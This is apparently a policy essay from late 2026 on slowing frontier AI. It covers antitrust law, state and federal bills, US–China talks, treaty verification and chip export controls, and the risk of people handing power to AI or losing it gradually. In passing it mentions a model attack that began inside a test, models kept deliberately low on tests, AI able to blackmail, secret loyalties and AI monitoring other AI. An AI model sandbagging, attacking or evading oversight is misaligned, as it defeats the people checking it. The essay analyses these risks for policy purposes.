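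The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to rivals that do research or set standards together. Courts must weigh the benefits of their project, and if the companies have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration has dismissed the request as an attempt to shield their businesses from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

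Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it begins work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is probably right about admitting evaluators or publishing safety research, which a company can do by itself. His claim would be much weaker if OpenAI and its rivals agreed on a maximum pace. A law that set the pace would remove the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and it would let the state punish any company that broke it.

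### The rules that exist today

No law sets such a pace yet. These are the main rules and accords as of early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
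| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois's law | Audits begin in 2028 | An independent audit every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits |
| US–China dialogue | Talks under way | Warn each other about serious incidents |

The EU AI Act is the strictest of these. Its toughest duties for general-purpose AI normally apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the same threshold as the Sanders and Casar bill. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and have a dangerous model taken off the European market. But the act largely exempts research and development before release. A company in San Francisco could use a new model for months to build the next one without selling either in Europe.

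The state laws work mainly through disclosure. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks, while Illinois will require outside checks that companies comply. A company can comply with both laws and still develop AI as fast as it likes, provided it is honest about its methods. The White House accord is weaker still. Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

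On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the recommendations, companies would also have to let independent testers examine their models both during training and before release. Newsom has already signed laws that create a framework for these testers and a register of AI auditors.

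The cap would limit how much computing power a company may give AI systems that do AI research. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California matters more than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree, and because companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within a few months. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin is campaigning for the plan and admits that companies could challenge it in court. The state would also have to distinguish AI that does research from AI that only helps a person do it. Even so, this proposal is the most likely to become the first American law limiting the speed of AI development.

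### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but only one of the serious contenders would let it directly limit the pace of development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Department's testing body set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also limit inputs such as computing power and require people to supervise the research.

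A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because a company could deliberately keep its models' test scores low. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. The bill's sponsors seem to want both kinds of limit.

The bill's timetable is a serious weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law on the day the new Congress meets in January 2027, the limits on pace could begin in July 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, four months earlier.

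Another bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover the danger that prompted it, despite careful drafting. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the end of the year. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a powerful AI system be slowed or stopped, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to customers and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

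The original FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That could stop one dangerous project but would not control the overall pace of AI development, because the secretary would have to wait until a catastrophe was close. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would go furthest towards limiting the pace. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026).

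Trump could veto any of these bills. The SAFE AI Act has the strongest claim to bipartisan support, but so far it has one Republican sponsor. Unless Trump changes his mind, California is likely to act before the federal government, and neither can pass a law that binds China.

### How much lead the United States could spend

The size of the American lead determines how long the United States could wait alone. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

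Each 90-day wait would shorten the American lead over Chinese companies by less than 90 days, because American researchers would keep working with older models in the meantime. Chinese companies also learn from American ones, partly by studying their published methods. Amodei accuses some of them of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the models they learn from improve more slowly, their progress is likely to slow too. Even if every wait stopped American progress completely while Chinese companies continued at full speed, it would take two waits to use up a six-month lead and four to use up a 12-month lead.

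The United States can therefore slow down briefly without China's help and keep its lead, but probably not for several years. Congress does not have to wait for Beijing to sign a treaty before acting. Slowing down alone does not help much, though, if the necessary delay is longer than the lead.

A lead also matters more when progress is fast. If AI development doubles in speed, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before. The leading country then has more to lose by slowing down, and the country behind has more reason to fear never catching up. Both would find it easier to slow down before the loop speeds up than afterward.

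### What Beijing objected to

China's government and its newspapers reacted angrily to Amodei's first essay. The *Global Times*, a state-backed tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin’den yapay zekada yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt*.

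The complaint about Amodei's purpose has some basis. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay urged the US government to block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres in other countries. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead (ANI, *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*). To Beijing, the offer looks like a request to slow down and remain behind the United States.

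Amodei would answer that he wants the lead because a Chinese dictatorship with superintelligence would endanger everyone. That may be true, but it gives the dictatorship no reason to sign an agreement to slow down. An agreement has to leave both sides better off than racing would, even if one side behaves much worse than the other.

The Chinese reaction was less hostile to restraint than the headlines suggest. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, but it also called for cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The same article notes that Chinese standards officials have warned AI might go beyond human control. The day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, the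 minister of state security, called for faster work to prevent and control the risks of AI.

Judging by public statements, Beijing looks more like a player in an assurance game than Washington does, since Trump calls the danger a hoax. But these statements are poor evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would also praise cooperation, and China is still trying to catch up. Only negotiations can make clear what each side would accept.

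### The talks so far

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, their governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of the aims he listed would limit how fast either country develops AI.

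The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gives the example of an AI that accidentally shuts down a hospital with a cyberattack. If an American agent did that in Shanghai, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations now allow.

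Other countries want a say too. In September several heads of state published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute's response, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), urged immediate limits on AI self-improvement. Some smaller countries have real influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

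### How anyone could check

A treaty without inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous germ warfare programme for about two decades. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles worked much better. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched what came through the gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Missiles are easier to count than software, so inspectors under an AI treaty would need something equally tangible to check.

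Chips are the obvious thing to monitor under an agreement to slow down. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to register them and keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

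The limit on unregistered clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need roughly two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat with one unregistered cluster could not exceed the training limit quickly. Linking ten such clusters would cut the time to about ten weeks, and better training methods would shorten it further.

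Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph them. Individual chips are much harder to track. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that agents from the US Commerce Department spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department. The department did not put new restrictions on Megaspeed until 23 November. If American officials struggle to find out where one customer's chips are, a treaty could not rely on sales records alone.

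Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. While a company trains a model, it regularly saves a copy of the model's internal numbers and a record of the data it used. An inspector later picks some intervals between copies at random, repeats the training for each, and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

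This catches lies about a declared training run, but it misses runs on undeclared chips. It also works less well for newer kinds of training, in which a model spends most of its computing time attempting problems. That looks much like answering customers' questions to an inspector who sees only the chips.

Evaluators inside a company can see what the company uses its chips for, and worried engineers can talk to them. But they miss any project the company keeps from them, and even Anthropic, which invited METR in, controlled what METR could publish. The problem is worse between rival countries, because an inspector who knows enough to judge a Chinese model may also know enough to help an American company copy it, and vice versa.

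*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how to combine such methods in six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. With enough layers, a government that fooled one would probably be caught by another. But the paper finds that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to depend mainly on counting chips and on people willing to share what they know.

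How well verification works also depends on what the treaty limits:

- A cap on the size of training runs is the easiest to check, because a big run needs many chips in known places.
- A waiting period is harder. Inspectors would have to tell whether a new model was writing code for a customer or for its own successor.
- A ban on dangerous research is the hardest. MIRI's draft includes one, because a better method could make a small number of chips dangerous, but enforcing it would mean watching what scientists work on.

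Unfortunately, the faster AI improves itself, the more the second and third kinds of limit matter compared with the first. Even people who do not yet want a treaty therefore have a good reason to start building the monitoring devices now.

Inspections only need to catch serious cheating before the cheater overtakes everyone else. If a secret project needed a year to do that and inspectors would probably find it within three months, there would be little point in cheating. If faster AI progress cut the year to two months, the same inspectors would probably find the project too late. MIRI warns that advances in AI could make its proposal less effective, and it does not claim that governments are ready to sign.

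### Chips as a bargaining tool

Export controls are the strongest pressure the United States can put on China. China's companies want American chips, and the controls help preserve the lead that would let America pause alone for a while. But recent policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

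If each of those chips performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and all of them worked together perfectly, they would reach the Sanders and Casar threshold in about three hours. Selling so many chips without conditions would give away much of what Washington has to offer and make it harder to slow down alone.

Since then the policy has become stricter. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Members of both parties also want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them.

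A permanent ban would protect the lead but give up leverage over China. In a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty for racing works only if the other side can avoid it by waiting, and under a permanent ban China would lose access to the chips either way. The ban would also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would make a later treaty harder to verify because the output would not appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records. Defenders of the ban could argue that Congress could lift it in return for a treaty, but Chinese negotiators might not count on that, because both chambers and a president would have to agree.

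Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". These aims are compatible for modest agreements, such as the incident channel, which China accepted with the controls in place. They conflict once the United States asks China to slow down, because China would want something in return, most obviously chips.

The best offer would probably be for the United States to sell China some chips on condition that they stay in registered data centres, report their location and remain open to inspection. China would get computing power it wants, and the United States would learn more about how China uses it than it would under a ban. China might take the chips, learn from them and then expel the inspectors, but Washington could limit that risk by selling a few thousand at a time and stopping at the first violation. Nvidia has already started to require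 some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, so part of such a system could be tested before any treaty exists.

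## Whether people would still govern themselves

Even if the inspections work, AI systems do what their operators ask, and nobody dies, people could lose their say in how they live. They might give it up deliberately because AI makes better decisions. They might lose it gradually as companies and governments stop needing them. Or a few people might control so much AI that they could ignore everyone else. Humanity would survive in each case, but human rights would not be protected, because they include a say in government.

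### Handing over on purpose

A handover means letting AI systems make the decisions that direct society. The argument for a planned handover is that people already defer to those with better judgment. Airline passengers let pilots decide when to descend, and many countries let central bankers set interest rates. If an AI could prevent more wars and recessions than any parliament, keeping parliament in charge would lead to more deaths.

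A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 2: Every Debate on AI* doubted that people should still decide economic policy once radical superintelligence exists. The commenter could imagine a good future in which one superintelligence enforced a few hard limits, such as a ban on building another, and left people free within them, but would not really say people remained in control in that future.

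Central banks are a weaker precedent for delegating power to AI than they seem, because a parliament can change a bank's mandate or replace its governors. People have handed over power, rather than delegated it, when they can't take it back or no longer understand enough to know whether they should.

Amodei objects more broadly to government by AI. Since ancient Greece, he writes, advocates of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he would not give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to AI. Calculation alone also can't establish which decision is better. An AI could calculate how many lives a lower speed limit would save, but not how much extra travel time a country should accept to save them.

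### The November dispute

Critics call support for handing society over to AI "handoverism", and in November 2026 the heads of several AI companies rejected it. Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for people losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also asked the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, Common Dreams reports.

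Three days later the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported the opposite view at Anthropic, a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the idea a "silent consensus" and said it was extremely common among people who work on AI safety. He added that some of them think a handover is good and others don't.

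Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post in full. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disavowed handoverism.

The Straits Times quoted two of Amodei's earlier remarks alongside his denial. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to people and other AI systems. In February 2026 he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI, referring to life-and-death decisions. Neither remark shows that he wants AI to govern, since the first is a prediction and the second could describe a machine that reads heart scans. Mowshowitz looked for a public statement that Amodei wants this, and the closest he found was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. The evidence against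 Amodei is therefore thin. The claim about his colleagues is harder to judge because it comes from anonymous sources and rival companies would benefit if people believed it.

Amodei distinguishes between AI governing the world and AI completing particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He has mixed views about the tasks and complains, fairly, that his rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. But his distinction is harder to maintain than he suggests. A minister could let AI draft the budget, then let it choose which schools to inspect, then let it answer letters from voters. Each step automates one task, but after enough of them the minister would only be signing off on AI's decisions.

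The same could happen inside an AI company. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September. Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he hasn't specified how much is enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants companies to tell the government how much of this work they have automated. Such reports would at least let outsiders see a handover as it happens.

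On 30 November OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. It didn't explain who would judge whether control was being surrendered. Rodriguez points out that a year earlier the company had given itself room to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. That makes its promise to stop hard to rely on.

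### Why control could slip away anyway

Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but he writes in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He thinks every company is heading for a handover, because the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last.

Human control is unstable when it depends on officials overruling an AI adviser more accurate than they are. Suppose a minister makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 80 percent of the time, while her AI adviser is right 95 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 23 of every 100 decisions. The adviser is right in 19 of those cases and the minister in 4, so when she overrules it, she makes things worse about five times out of six. A conscientious minister who kept records would stop overruling it, and so would give up control for a good reason, without any law or vote.

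Competition adds to the pressure. If an AI is usually right and much faster than people, a company whose managers check its every decision will lose to one whose managers don't. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon observed that whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up "giving more of oneself" to the technology. The pressure is weakest where a decision depends on what people value, but few decisions are clearly only about values or only about facts.

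Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, thinks people can stay in control with AI's help. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, and would keep the trustworthy systems ahead of any misaligned ones so that those never become capable enough, relative to the defences, to endanger the world. Barak says this will fail on the present course. The plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and he has not found a good way to choose or enforce one.

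His proposal also deals mainly with AI that disobeys, so it would not help the minister, whose adviser is loyal but better at her job than she is. She needs a way to direct work she cannot follow. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay in the form of a story, imagines a woman called Alice who runs a company whose research she cannot understand. An AI assistant carries out her plans, and the essay describes her as "meaningfully in control". Elected politicians already do something like this when they run a health service without knowing any medicine. They set goals, hear rival experts and replace managers who fail. They can also ask an independent doctor whether the managers are telling the truth, whereas Alice would have to ask another AI.

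In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, writing as chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed avoiding the problem by building a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people and stay within limits. He wanted systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, rather than one highly autonomous system with unlimited scope. His best example was a Microsoft program that correctly diagnosed about 85 percent of a set of very hard published cases, compared with about 20 percent for practising doctors working without colleagues or reference books.

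A program that only diagnoses diseases leaves people in control of the hospital, the health budget and the law, but it isn't a superintelligence in the usual sense. Suleyman's proposal is most convincing as an argument for building excellent specialised tools instead of a superintelligence. It becomes much harder to sustain if a rival sells a general system that diagnoses equally well and also runs the hospital.

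Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only known plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad in some other way. He is right that no company has published a convincing alternative. But his plan isn't stable on its own either, because someone would have to stop every company and state that wants to build it.

### How institutions could stop needing people

People could lose control even if nobody planned a handover and no system was superintelligent. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that existing trends and incentives could be enough. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without them. The argument goes roughly like this:

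1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. A company that refuses on principle loses customers.
2. Wages become a smaller part of all income, so businesses earn less by making what ordinary people want and more by serving whoever owns the AI.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. They can also staff offices, police forces and armies with AI. They have less to gain from educating people and less to lose by ignoring them.
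4. AI produces most news, entertainment and even companionship. Ideas then spread because they suit the systems that produce them, whether or not they help people live well.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Rich AI companies lobby for laws that speed up automation, and people who want to resist have less money, fewer allies in government and less influence over public debate.

People might not feel poorer while this was happening. Suppose wages make up 60 of an economy worth 100. If AI made the economy ten times as large and wages doubled, workers could buy twice as much as before, but their share of income would fall from 60 percent to 12 percent. Politicians and advertisers who used to compete for workers' support would have more to gain by appealing to whoever received the rest.

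The third step has a partial precedent in countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so the federal government depends on Americans having jobs. A government funded by oil depends much less on its citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway has stayed democratic, though it was a democracy before it found oil. The precedent suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state no longer depends on its people's work. But oil states still need people to work as soldiers, clerks and nurses, and a state with superintelligent AI might not.

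Giving everyone a share in AI companies would address the second step, since people would then have an income without a job. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut the payment by about half. A dividend protects people only while they have enough political power to defend it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that they will lose that power.

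*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Many things could interrupt that progress. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and angry voters have changed the course of industrial societies before. This is a good objection to the early steps of the scenarios but a weaker one to the later steps, because by then people would have lost much of their power to intervene. The best time to write protections into law is therefore while employers and governments still depend on people.

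### When a few people command the systems

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone intending it, but a small group could also take power on purpose. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens and a large network of informers. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

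AI could replace informers and soldiers. A plot would then need fewer people, which would make it easier to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 10 has about a 90 percent chance.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, fears that power could become extremely concentrated if a few people with powerful computers can do work that once took thousands of experts, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. OpenAI says in *built for broad benefit* that it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Selling cheap access to everyone would spread the benefits of AI but not control over it, because the company could still change the model or cut a customer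 off.

The same fear exists between countries. In March 2025 Wang, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a "strategic monopoly on power". Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* explains their argument that a state threatens its rivals whether it loses control of a superintelligence or keeps it. The rivals might therefore sabotage its data centres first. The newsletter doubts that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace as well as nuclear deterrence has, because a country can see a missile coming and knows what it will do, whereas nobody can be sure what a superintelligence would let a rival do.

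Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, worries less about extinction than about a few companies using powerful AI to weaken the public. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he says he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Alignment of this kind makes dangerous creators more dangerous. But a superintelligent system that doesn't follow its creators' goals could endanger everyone, so his position makes sense only together with the pause on AI that he also supports.

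Some protection might come from systems that refuse certain orders, as the Soviet unit did. In a 2025 report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommended training AI not to help anyone seize power illegally, and checking models for secret loyalties to whoever built them. This seems sensible, but an AI that refuses illegitimate orders has to judge which orders are illegitimate, and in a disputed election that judgement could decide who governs. Protecting people from a tyrant would then require handing a little political power to the AI. The rules for refusing should at least be public and approved by a legislature, rather than written by one company.

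### Whether institutions have time to adapt

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models about every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. At that rate, each company would release between 17 and 26 models in the two years between elections to the U.S. House of Representatives. Most would be small improvements, but voters would still be judging candidates on promises about systems that had since changed many times.

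Making a law often takes longer than the time between elections. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and they took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency, but people's rights often suffer. Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. If AI develops so fast that every law about it is an emergency law, presidents and security agencies are likely to gain power even if the technology stays under control.

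For workers, how quickly AI replaces jobs may matter more than how many it replaces. Suppose AI eliminates 30 percent of today's jobs and each displaced worker needs two years to retrain and find another job.

| Time over which the jobs disappear | Jobs lost each year | Workers between jobs at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1% | about 2% |
| 10 years | 3% | about 6% |
| 3 years | 10% | about 20% |

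A welfare system could cope with the first row, but the last would resemble the Great Depression. Two years is probably optimistic. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American towns hit hard by Chinese imports still had depressed employment in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge in imports levelled off. AI might also learn the new jobs while people were retraining for them.

A slower pace would help most against a concentration of power, because a lead over rivals is worth less when progress is slow. It would also give legislators time to decide which decisions AI may never make. It would do little by itself against gradual disempowerment, because people may put up with losing rights over thirty years that they would notice losing overnight. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore proposes further steps, such as measuring how much influence people still have and adopting new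 rules to strengthen it.

### What the public has agreed to

Three news reports since December 2025 cover polls about the pace of AI: the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Poll questions about superintelligence itself are rarer. The Future of Life Institute asked one in autumn 2025, and Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported an earlier one commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank.

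| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | How should AI development proceed? | Slow down; very few want to stop completely |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80%, 20% |
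| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64%: not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |

The questions are paraphrased here, and their exact wording can affect the answers. "Careful" sounds flattering, so few people would choose its opposite. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, so its question deserves extra suspicion, but news organisations with no obvious stake in a ban found similar majorities for caution. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

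Most people in the CBS poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. This is consistent with wanting a slower pace, if China slows down too. The polls suggest support for a mutual slowdown, but they don't show that Americans would accept a slowdown if it meant losing the lead.

The polls show that companies cannot claim the public's silent approval for the present pace. They don't show consent, which would require people to understand a specific proposal and be able to refuse it. The table includes no question about whether people would accept a 5 percent risk of extinction in exchange for cures, or let an AI set their taxes. Using ChatGPT isn't consent to its successor either, since, as Rodriguez notes, people could keep using today's models if companies stopped building stronger ones.

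People also disagree about who should decide for them. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But when Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so even a voter who cared only about AI would have had trouble expressing that concern in November's elections. The political theorist Elke Schwarz complained in 2023 that power was already so consolidated that the public could not refuse.

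Ireland found a better way to settle the question of abortion, which its politicians had avoided for decades. In November 2016, an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, began hearing evidence about the country's ban. They recommended ending it, and in May 2018 the country voted to do so by about two to one. An American assembly on superintelligence could ask what risk people would accept and which decisions must stay with them. But the Irish process took 18 months. At their pace of last June, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release at least a dozen models in that time. The result would also affect the whole world, and Americans are only about 4 percent of its population.
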